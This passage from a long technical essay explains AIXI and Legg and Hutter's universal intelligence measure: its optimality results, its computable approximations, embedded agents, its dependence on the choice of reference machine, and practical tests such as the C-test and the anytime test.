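An agent that considered only the next reward would pull the left lever, which always gives 0.2. The right lever gives 0.5 with a probability of 1/3, or about 0.17 on average. AIXI considers the total reward from both pulls. If it starts with the left lever, it learns nothing about which environment it is in, because that lever gives the same reward in A and B. Its best second pull is then left again, for a total of 0.4. If it starts with the right lever, there is a 1/3 chance of getting 0.5. The environment must then be B, so AIXI pulls right again,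 for a total of 1.0. There is a 2/3 chance of getting nothing. The environment must then be A, so AIXI switches to the left lever, for a total of 0.2. Starting with the right lever therefore gives an average total of about 0.47, so AIXI pulls right first.

AIXI tries the right lever because it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up. It explores only for this reason, since the formula contains no instruction to explore. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with programs that get a bonus for anything new. AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

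### Why no agent scores higher

Alexander and colleagues' result that one environment can replace the weighted sum of an agent's values holds because value is linear in the environment. Let ξ (xi) be the weighted mixture of all the candidates, which gives each course of events the probability Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(…) from AIXI's formula. Let h be one complete course of interaction, R(h) its total reward, and μ^π(h) the probability that it occurs when agent π acts in environment μ. Then

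$$V(\pi,\xi)=\sum_h R(h)\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\mu^{\pi}(h)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\sum_h R(h)\,\mu^{\pi}(h)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}V(\pi,\mu)=\Upsilon(\pi)$$

Changing the order of the two sums is enough to show that an agent's score is its value in the mixture. Hutter defined AIXI as the agent with the highest possible value in the mixture.

In the lever example, one can check this by working out how several strategies would score before the lamp lights:

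| Strategy | Value in A (weight 1/8) | Value in B (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.063 |
| Always pull right | 0 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Try right first, and switch if it pays nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.056 |
| AIXI: try right first only if the lamp lights | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.069 |

No agent gets a higher weighted average reward than AIXI, though some do better in particular environments. For example, always pulling left earns more than AIXI in environment A. Strictly, AIXI is only guaranteed the highest average if it and the score use the same set of environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that Hutter's version of AIXI also considers environments that may stop responding partway through. Legg and Hutter's measure leaves these out.

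The theorem shows that AIXI scores highest on the measure, but this is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence, because the measure grew out of a ranking that Hutter had designed to put AIXI first. If someone replaced the universal prior with any other set of weights, the same proof would show that some ideal agent came first. Better evidence would be that AIXI has abilities one would expect of a supremely intelligent agent but that the definition does not stipulate.

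### What AIXI learns and what it can miss

The strongest results concern prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of zeros and ones that involves no chance, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. AIXI has much of this ability. Hutter proved that its estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the true value. But AIXI generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes.

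To see why this matters, suppose the lamp in the lever example lights half the time in both environments, so that it carries no information. A then remains four times as probable as B. Pulling left twice still gives 0.4, while trying the right lever first now gives an average of 0.36, so AIXI pulls left twice. If it is in B, it gets 0.4 when it could have had 1.0, even though its predictions about its own rewards are correct throughout.

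More pulls would make it worth testing the right lever, but the difficulty returns in games that never end. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually perform optimally on average in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it does not, and extended the result to any agent of this kind with a fixed prior. The basic idea is that AIXI eventually stops experimenting. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other has never given any. In some computable environment, the second lever starts giving 1.0 just after AIXI stops trying it. AIXI's experience there is the same as if the second lever still gave nothing, so it keeps pulling the first and gets half the reward it could, forever.

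AIXI lacks asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and that of the best policy, starting from the same situation, shrinks to zero over time. It is weakly so if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent is strongly optimal across all computable environments that involve no chance, under any reasonable way of discounting future rewards. Weakly optimal agents exist for these environments under some kinds of discounting, but none of them is computable. The one they constructed resembles AIXI with an extra component that makes it keep exploring, though less and less often.

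It is not clear that AIXI should meet this standard. Some environments contain traps, where rewards are very low and escape is impossible. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, points out that every policy counts as asymptotically optimal once it is in a trap, because no other policy could do better from there. An agent that doesn't know where the traps are can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint about BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, which has to explore even when it knows that doing so will very probably lose reward or be dangerous. An agent that declines such risks may be acting sensibly, so Orseau's theorem does not by itself show that AIXI is unintelligent. The theorem does show that AIXI's initial assumptions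 can permanently limit what it achieves, because it may never gather the evidence that would correct them.

AIXI is "Pareto optimal", but this does not set it apart from other agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that when the environments include all computable ones, every agent has this property, even one that does nothing. If a rival ever acts differently from a given agent, some environment gives the maximum reward forever after the given agent's action at that point and no reward after any other action, so the rival does worse there.

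Legg and Hutter also state that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so, including many standard prediction and learning problems. The theorem behind this claim concerns an agent that considers a given class of possible environments. If some policy eventually becomes optimal in every environment in that class, so does the agent. AIXI's class, which contains all computable environments, doesn't meet this condition because no policy eventually becomes optimal in all of them. Leike and Hutter showed that, with a badly chosen prior, AIXI can fail even at simple problems that involve repeatedly choosing between a few slot machines.

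### Computable approximations

Nobody can build AIXI because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity and AIXI's planning covers an astronomical number of possible futures. A finite lookup table could score almost as high as AIXI, but knowing that such a table exists is not enough to work out its entries.

Some incomputable things are easier to approximate than others. A quantity is "limit-computable" if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has. AIXI is not limit-computable, but an agent that comes within any fixed margin of its performance is. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, used these near-optimal policies to construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is still weakly optimal in all computable environments, including ones that involve chance.

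Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of how much reward it will get, and AIXItl admits only programs that provably do not overestimate. It then follows the one with the highest estimate, so it does at least as well as any other admissible program within the same limits. AIXItl needs about t × 2^l computing steps in every round. Even with l = 100, which is far too short for any interesting program, that is about 10^30 × t steps.

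In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. They replaced the set of all computable environments with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit of a perception from the most recent bits of the history. An efficient algorithm can average over all these models at once, again giving more weight to simpler ones. To choose actions, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones instead of examining them all. The same program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man with a limited view, without being told the rules. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. These results showed that the idea can work on small problems, but the program is far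 less general than the agent in the original definition.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. But they see a connection, because training a very large model to predict internet text can count as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method. On this view, adding planning to such a model would follow AIXI's design. They call the arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive.

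### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. It affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects it only through perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and the laws of physics govern its computations. AIXI can consider that its rewards might stop, but not that something in the world might change how it chooses actions. The universal intelligence score has the same limitation, because no environment in the sum can damage or reprogram the agent. An agent therefore gets no credit for protecting its own hardware.

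AIXI's candidate environments also cannot contain an exact copy of AIXI, because they are all computable or nearly so and AIXI is not. When two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has its true environment among its candidates, so the theorem that their predictions converge does not apply.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing agent to the candidates does not solve this. If the second agent adds the first one's policy to its candidates, its own best policy may change. The first agent then has to add that new policy, which may change its own best policy in turn, and so on. The solution has to be a set of candidates that already contains the best policies of agents who use that set. Game theorists call the search for such a set the grain of truth problem.

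In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a tool for this, the reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program can consult the same device. A program could ask the oracle what it is about to do and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in such cases, so that the program produces each output half the time and neither answer is wrong.

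In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains all the computable ones. The set also contains the best strategies for agents who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using. The construction is entirely limit-computable, so in this respect it is easier to approximate than AIXI. They also proved that certain agents which know neither the game nor their opponents will come close to a Nash equilibrium, so that none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone. These agents repeatedly pick one candidate at random, according to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true, whereas AIXI averages over all its candidates.

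Other researchers have changed how the agent makes its decisions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it, and picks the action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction, except in a small fixed share of rounds, when it acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually gets within any chosen margin of optimal performance if its settings suit that margin and its candidate predictors include the correct one. They also repaired the corresponding proof for Self-AIXI by adding the same kind of random exploration. Random exploration does not avoid traps, however. The correct predictor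 for AIQI also depends on what AIQI itself will do, so the grain of truth problem returns, and Kim and Lee's solution is again a reflective oracle.

Neither Self-AIXI nor AIQI treats its own actions as evidence about how the rest of the world works. The most direct way for an agent to do this is to predict its actions and perceptions as a single sequence, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter found a very simple environment, in which the reward is 1 or 0 according to whether the agent's last action was 1 or 0, and showed that for some sequences of actions the joint predictor never reliably learns the rule. These sequences are incomputable, and an adversary would have to choose them. Whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by its own choices remains an open question. A technical correction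 to the predictor's probabilities lets it learn any environment that does not involve chance.

Meulemans and colleagues also predict actions and perceptions together, but they choose the candidates so that the agent's own behaviour is among them. Each candidate is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its surroundings. The agent gives more weight to simpler universes, and describing two similar agents takes a shorter program than describing two unrelated ones, so it starts out inclined to believe that others may resemble it. This affects how it acts in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will do whatever it does, so it cooperates.

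The cooperation depends on both embeddedness and an assumption about rational choice. Meulemans and colleagues let the agent treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, as in evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, where only an action's effects matter, the agent would betray its copy even if it knew they were identical. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it makes cooperation possible, so their result does not show which theory is right.

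These newer agents can represent themselves and one another, but their definitions still assume unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the main weakness of the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles. A real machine might rewrite its own software to think faster or better. It is unclear how the theory would describe this, since the ideal agent already has unlimited computing power.

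## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The reference machine, or programming language, determines how long each program is and therefore how much weight each environment gets. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they did not prove this. AIXI is certain to have the highest universal intelligence only on the reference machine that it uses itself, and later researchers constructed universal machines on which it scores almost nothing.

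### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Switching from one universal machine U to another, V, changes the complexity of every string by at most the same constant c:

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every } x$$

By the invariance theorem, an environment's complexity on two universal machines differs by at most a constant c, which is no more than the length of the longer of the two programs that translate between the machines. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so changing the machine multiplies or divides any weight by at most 2^c. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the corresponding result for the probabilities that two machines assign to strings. It adds that researchers in this field regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

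The theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, measures the loss of a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. A forecast of 50% has a loss of one bit, and a correct forecast of 100% has a loss of zero. If a predictor averages over many candidates, its total loss never exceeds that of a candidate with starting weight w by more than −log w, however long the sequence. Suppose the best candidate has a weight of 2^(−20) on one machine and 2^(−35) on another. The predictor's total excess loss is then at most 20 bits on the first machine and 35 on the second, a difference that hardly matters over a million forecasts. However, Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

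A ranking of agents has no such protection. The universal intelligence score is an average over the prior itself, so there is no growing body of data next to which the constant becomes negligible. Take the earlier example of a specialist and a generalist in three environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Suppose that on a second machine the first and last of these swap places:

| Complexities of the three environments | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
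|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 8 bits | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| 8, 5 and 3 bits | 0.129 | 0.047 |

The ranking has reversed even though no environment's complexity has changed by more than 5 bits and the invariance theorem therefore holds with c = 5. The theorem guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than 2^(2c) times as high as the other, which is 1,024 times here. Few agents could differ by that much, because some simple environments reward every agent.

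The constant can also be far larger than 5. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) imagines tossing a coin a million times and recording the results as a string s. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for s will almost certainly be about a million bits long. Müller then defines a second machine that prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would, so it is still universal. The probability that a random program prints s is more than a half on the second machine, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary one.

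### A machine that favours one environment

Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, used a similar trick to show that Legg and Hutter's measure can be biased unless one restricts the reference machine. For any environment μ and any small number ε, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(\pi,\mu)\;\le\;\Upsilon(\pi)\;<\;\tfrac{1}{2}V(\pi,\mu)+\varepsilon$$

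On Hibbard's machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the environment μ, which gives μ a weight of 1/2. A program for any other environment has to start with n + 1 zeros, followed by the program an ordinary machine would need. The agent's value in μ therefore determines its score to within ε, the total weight of all the other environments. With n = 10, ε is less than 0.001.

If μ is chess, Deep Blue scores close to 1/2 on this machine, and a fast learner that has never seen a chessboard may score close to zero. The very low score that Legg and Hutter expected for Deep Blue depends on using a machine for which chess takes a long program.

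Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, so if two agents differ in value in any environment, each does better than the other in some environment. Hibbard's construction can make either of these environments decide the score. The first agent therefore scores higher on one universal machine and the second scores higher on another, even if one agent is AIXI and the other always repeats the same action.

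### Machines on which AIXI scores almost nothing

Leike and Hutter construct their examples by scaling down all the weights in a universal prior by the same factor and giving the freed weight to a computable environment of their choice. The result is still a universal prior because every environment keeps some weight. They also discount rewards and rescale them so that an agent's value always lies between 0 and 1.

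In the simplest case, the chosen environment has a heaven and a hell. An agent in heaven gets the maximum reward forever, and an agent in hell gets nothing forever. The agent's first action decides where it goes. AIXI is incomputable, but its first action is just one particular action, so a short program can specify it. Let that action lead to hell and every other action lead to heaven. With ε = 0.01, this environment gets 99% of the weight and the original prior keeps 1%. Writing Υ for an agent's score under the original prior, the new scores are

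$$\text{AIXI: } 0.99\times 0+0.01\times\Upsilon\le 0.01$$
$$\text{Rival: } 0.99\times 1+0.01\times\Upsilon\ge 0.99$$

The rival can be any agent that starts with a different action, including one that repeats that action forever and learns nothing. In 2008, Hibbard described a related case in which an environment uses a table of AIXI's possible behaviour over the first n rounds to give AIXI no reward and a rival the maximum.

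In the heaven-or-hell case, AIXI uses the original machine and the score uses the new one. An AIXI that used the new machine would avoid the wrong action. The "dogmatic prior" instead leaves the score unchanged and gives AIXI a bad machine. Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. They add an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows this policy, but sends the agent to hell the first time it does anything else. They give this environment an initial weight 1/ε times that of the original mixture.

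With ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that it will go to hell if it pulls the right lever. Pulling it therefore has an expected value of less than 0.01, even if the right lever would otherwise give the maximum reward. AIXI keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it obeys, nothing it observes can change its belief in the threat, because the threatening environment and the original mixture make the same predictions unless it disobeys.

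The same prior can make AIXI bad at prediction. Suppose AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the prior commits it to a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then do worse than an agent that guesses at random. A change of reference machine would worsen the predictions of Solomonoff's method by only a limited amount, because the method is not penalized for changing its forecasts.

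Leike and Hutter derive two general results from the dogmatic prior:

- For any given score, there is a machine that makes AIXI perform almost as badly as possible. Some finite table of actions comes close to the lowest possible score, and AIXI can be dogmatic about following that table. One only has to set ε below the small reward that the table still earns.
- For any computable policy, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. If the score itself uses a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing, then doing nothing is close to the most intelligent behaviour.

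"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also describes a reference machine whose "indifference prior" makes all agents tie if only the first m rounds count. Every program on this machine begins with m bits, one for each of those rounds, which determine whether the agent's two possible actions are swapped. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so no choice of actions is better than any other.

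### How unnatural the bad machines are

One could dismiss all these machines as freaks, and Leike and Hutter agree that people should consider the dogmatic and indifferent ones unnatural. It is harder to find a rule that excludes them. An obvious candidate is that an acceptable machine and an ordinary one should be able to imitate each other with short translating programs. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the lengths of these programs:

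| Machine | Bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate it | Bits it needs to imitate the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent for m rounds | A description of m, plus a fixed amount | m |
| Dogmatic about a policy | A description of the policy and of ε, plus a fixed amount | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The rule works against the indifferent machine if the agent's lifetime is long. For a million rounds, this machine needs up to a million extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits when ε = 0.01. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a description of the policy, which is short for a policy like "do nothing". So a machine can be very close to an ordinary one by this standard and still turn AIXI into an agent that does nothing. Legg and Hutter's remark that the constant is small for reasonable machines is therefore little reason to trust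 the rankings.

Leike and Hutter also object that the rule only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the ordinary machine to compare the others with.

The dogmatic machine seems wrong because it treats similar environments very differently. In an everyday programming language, a world that punishes every action except "do nothing" takes about as much code to describe as one that punishes "do nothing". The dogmatic machine gives the first far more weight for no apparent reason. Most people would recognise this as arbitrary, but the theory of computation has no definition of arbitrariness that would rule it out.

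### Why some environments must count for more

Weighting every environment equally would avoid the favouritism but make the measure useless. Legg and Hutter are right that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to their unequal weights, but a version Hibbard proved for finite environments helps explain what the weights must do.

Hibbard considers environments with a fixed number of internal states, none of which can recur. Each such environment has a counterpart that differs only in the reward after one action in one state. An agent can reach that state only once, so it behaves the same way in both environments until it gets there. That action then gives a reward of, say, 0 in one and 1 in the other. If all these environments have equal weight, the past gives no information about future rewards, so every agent has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard argues that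 the condition is less artificial than it looks because, according to current physics, the universe is finite and never returns to exactly the same state.

A measure can distinguish good learners from bad ones only if its weights favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future. Legg and Hutter's weights do this when the reference machine is an ordinary one. But such weights rely on an assumption about the world, and a critic can ask what justifies it. According to Sterkenburg, the standard view in machine learning is that every learning method needs assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

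Legg and Hutter's justification is Occam's razor, but Dominitz and Manski see no serious foundation for it. They add that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it in enormously different ways. They accept that simplicity can matter when comparing how much computation algorithms need. They point out that arguments for the razor in machine learning mostly concern whether predictions carry over to new data, and do not depend on the truth being simple. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) extends the objection to public policy, where the razor's relevance to decisions is "not evident".

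Dominitz and Manski criticise the economist Milton Friedman for telling scientists to pick a single hypothesis on partly arbitrary grounds instead of giving predictions under every plausible one. This criticism does not apply to universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's formula keeps every computable environment and uses simplicity only to weight them. Dominitz and Manski's complaint that simplicity is vague is more damaging. Kolmogorov complexity was supposed to replace the vague word with a number, but it does so only once someone has picked a reference machine, and Occam's razor gives no basis for picking one. On the heaven-or-hell machine, the simplest world is one that punishes AIXI's first action, so an agent that treats that world as the most likely is following Occam's razor.

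Another complaint is that short programs dominate the sum, whatever the reference machine. Hibbard points out that a few lucky early choices in simple environments can therefore count for more than good choices in very difficult ones. Hibbard also questions whether shorter programs should get more weight. Solomonoff's method favors them because it looks for a program that explains some data, and shorter explanations are better. An intelligence test uses programs as questions, and longer programs are harder questions, so they should arguably count for more.

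The weights must eventually shrink only because there are infinitely many environments. A finite version of the measure, such as Hibbard's, could set lower and upper limits on complexity and give more weight to the harder environments between them. That would stop a few trivial environments from dominating the score, though someone would have to choose the limits.

### Attempts to repair the weights

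Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for instance by counting its internal states and the symbols it uses. This would exclude a machine with a million random bits built in. But the count depends on how machines are described, and a different way of describing them could make a different machine the simplest. It is also unclear how much bias a small machine could still have. Hibbard proposes an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, deliberately skewing the environments towards the physical world, which people describe largely with numbers.

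Müller tried to identify the natural machines without relying on subjective judgment, by assuming that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The machine with the million random bits can imitate an ordinary one after reading a single extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs the million bits to imitate it. Müller therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some universal machine, which becomes the next machine in the walk. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. One could then average over all machines to get a complexity that doesn't depend on choosing any one of them.

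The walk from machine to machine does not settle into a stable pattern. Müller constructed an endless series of machines, each very likely to imitate the next, and once the walk enters this series, it may never leave. He compared the machines to a computer virus that keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself. A stable pattern can exist if one allows only certain sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

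Müller's other argument is more general and applies to any promising set of machines. Swapping two of their outputs, so that they print the million random bits wherever they would have printed a single zero and vice versa, preserves all the mathematical properties that made the set promising. Strings are only names for things, and computation alone cannot determine which names are right. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

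Another approach is to look for properties that a good machine should have, without expecting them to single out one machine. Alexander and colleagues suggest that it should treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. Under the weak version of this condition, an agent scores zero if it would act the same way with rewards and punishments exchanged. Under the strong version, an agent and its punishment-seeking dual have opposite scores. They proved the two versions equivalent. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to act as the original or the dual would act the same way after the exchange, so it scores zero under the weak condition. Its score is also the average of the original's and the dual's, so their scores must be opposite. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) had argued that Legg and Hutter's measure can satisfy such a condition with a suitable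 choice of machine and encoding of environments.

Symmetry rules out the heaven-or-hell machine, if hell now means punishment. Under symmetry, an agent that ignores its rewards should score zero, but on that machine an agent that ignores them and always takes the lucky first action scores close to the maximum. Giving the same weight to a mirror-image environment, in which the lucky action leads to hell, restores symmetry because the two cancel out. But a symmetric machine can still favour one kind of task. For example, it could give nearly all the weight to chess and to a mirror image of chess in which winning brings punishment. A program that played only chess, and could tell from an early reward which version it was in, would then score very highly.

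Genewein and colleagues suggest giving more weight to tasks that interest humans, which would solve the problem in a different way. People could defend a set of weights by pointing to what they want machines to do. They could not defend weights that reward obeying a dogma about levers, because nobody wants a machine to do that. The score would then indicate how useful an agent is. However, Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that was not centred on humans at all, and this one would change whenever human interests did.

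In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander drops the weights and has each environment vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any voting system that meets certain reasonable conditions has a dictator, a single environment whose preferences decide the ranking. That would be a poor measure of intelligence, because in any single environment that does not involve chance, an agent that ignores everything it sees can match a brilliant agent by replaying the brilliant agent's actions.

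With infinitely many environments as voters, some voting systems have no dictator. Each corresponds to a "free ultrafilter", which is a list of the sets of environments that are big enough to win. For every set, either that set or the set of all remaining environments is on the list. If two sets are on the list, so is their overlap.

Agents can also be compared by letting environments vote, with a free ultrafilter deciding which sets of environments count as a majority. This removes the reference machine, but the choice of ultrafilter is also arbitrary. Suppose the environments are numbered, and one agent does better in all the even-numbered ones and another in all the odd-numbered ones. Some free ultrafilters make the first agent the winner and others the second, and nothing in the theory favours either. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write down a particular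 one. A finite set of environments can never be a majority, so the few simple environments that critics say have too much influence on universal intelligence have none under this method. For the same reason, no number of actual tests could settle a comparison.

### Whether the measure is universal and objective

The measure is still universal in scope. On any universal machine, it applies to every agent and gives some weight to every computable environment that Legg and Hutter allow. But the scores depend on the machine, so two people who use different machines can disagree about which agent is more intelligent without either of them making a mistake.

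Legg and Hutter also claimed that their measure does not depend on subjective criteria. This is true once the reference machine is fixed, because the score then doesn't depend on a judge's opinion or on how other agents perform. But choosing the machine requires a judgement about which environments matter, and none of the proposed repairs removes that judgement. For this reason, Leike and Hutter later called AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence.

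*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further and takes the result to suggest that there may be no correlation between simplicity and objective performance. The proofs don't establish this. Leike and Hutter constructed their machines to make AIXI fail, and they did not show that switching between two everyday programming languages would change the ranking of any interesting pair of agents. Nobody has proved that the ranking would stay the same, either. Anyone who uses the measure to compare two agents therefore has to say which reference machine they used and justify the choice, and should check whether the ranking holds on other machines.

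## Estimating the score in practical tests

Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, even after choosing a reference machine. Since the late 1990s, researchers have built tests that use the same mathematics but replace the parts that can't be computed with versions that can. They have tried these tests on simple learning programs and, in a few cases, on people.

### What a test has to replace

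Legg and Hutter's formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the rounds in each environment, and uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. The obvious way to estimate the score is to sample a limited number of environments, stop each one after a fixed number of rounds, and use a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

A randomly chosen program may run forever without producing the next perception, and no general method can identify all such programs in advance. Legg and Hutter also require a program to keep its total reward below 1, but the tester can't check whether it will.

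*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes problems with sampling environments according to the universal prior. An environment with a complexity of one bit would come up in half of all draws. If the tester discards repeats, the sample becomes a list of environments in rough order of complexity, and very complex ones hardly ever appear. Many of the simple ones would give every agent the same reward. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also question whether an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at every level.

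### Levin's Kt complexity and the C-test

The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity in the 1970s that counts a program's running time as well as its length:

$$Kt(x) := \min_{p}\,\{\, l(p)+\log_2 t(p,x) : U(p)=x \,\}$$

As before, l(p) is the length of program p in bits. The new term t(p, x) is the number of computing steps the reference machine takes to produce x from p. Doubling the running time adds as much to the total as making the program one bit longer. Suppose one program for x is 20 bits long and takes about a million (2^20) steps, while another is 30 bits long and takes 32 (2^5) steps. Their totals are 40 and 35, so Kt is calculated from the second program, whereas Kolmogorov complexity would be calculated from the first because it is shorter.

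Counting time makes the measure computable. Some program prints x symbol by symbol, and its total (length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its steps) sets an upper limit. If that total is 100, a 60-bit program can only do better if it finishes in fewer than 2^40 steps. The tester can therefore stop each candidate at its step limit, so programs that never halt are not a problem. But this can take an enormous amount of computing. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, mention a case in which finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

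That case comes from the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998, several years before Legg and Hutter's measure. The C-test asks for the next letter in a series, and Kt determines how hard each series is. Two of its items are:

- Kt of 9: a, d, g, j, … (answer: m)
- Kt of 12: a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (answer: g)

The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between two series, one that goes backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g).

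Any finite series can continue in many ways. For example, 58 can follow 2, 4, 6, 8. For the C-test, Hernández-Orallo therefore used only series whose simplest pattern has no alternative of similar complexity. This makes the answers less open to argument and reduces but does not eliminate their dependence on the reference machine. The tester also chooses how many items to include at each level of difficulty, which keeps easy items from dominating.

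When researchers gave the C-test and a conventional IQ test to the same people, the scores correlated highly. This is encouraging because the difficulty of the C-test's items comes from a formula, not from how other people performed on them. But it is not very surprising, since the C-test asks people to continue a series, which is a standard type of IQ question.

The C-test's similarity to IQ tests was a weakness when testing machines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a program from 2003 that did quite well on standard IQ tests with only about 960 lines of code. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues accepted that programs like this one showed the C-test was not universal. Legg and Veness add that the C-test leaves out exploration, because the subject looks at a series but never acts on anything.

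### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe moved from letter series to environments that respond to the subject's actions. They wanted what they called an anytime test, one for people, animals and machines that the tester could stop at any time and that would give more reliable results the longer it ran.

The anytime test adapts the complexity of its environments to the subject instead of drawing them from the universal prior, so it soon reaches a level that suits the particular person or program. This saves the time a fixed test would spend on environments that are far too easy or far too hard, and the simplest environments no longer determine nearly all of the score.

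Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restricted which environments could appear. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the subject's result is its average reward per round, since a total of positive rewards could grow just because the test ran longer. Each environment should be "balanced", meaning that an agent acting at random can expect an average of zero. An environment that gives a reward of 0.5 in every round fails this condition. In a balanced environment, an average reliably above zero means that the subject did better than chance.

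The other main condition is that the subject's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards. The subject can still make a mistake it cannot undo, but it can never reach a point where nothing it does matters. This rules out Leike and Hutter's heaven-or-hell environment. The disadvantage is that the test gives no credit for avoiding such traps, which a cautious agent might be good at. The tester must also choose a class of environments and a machine for measuring their complexity, so the choice of reference machine still matters.

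### Tests made of sampled games

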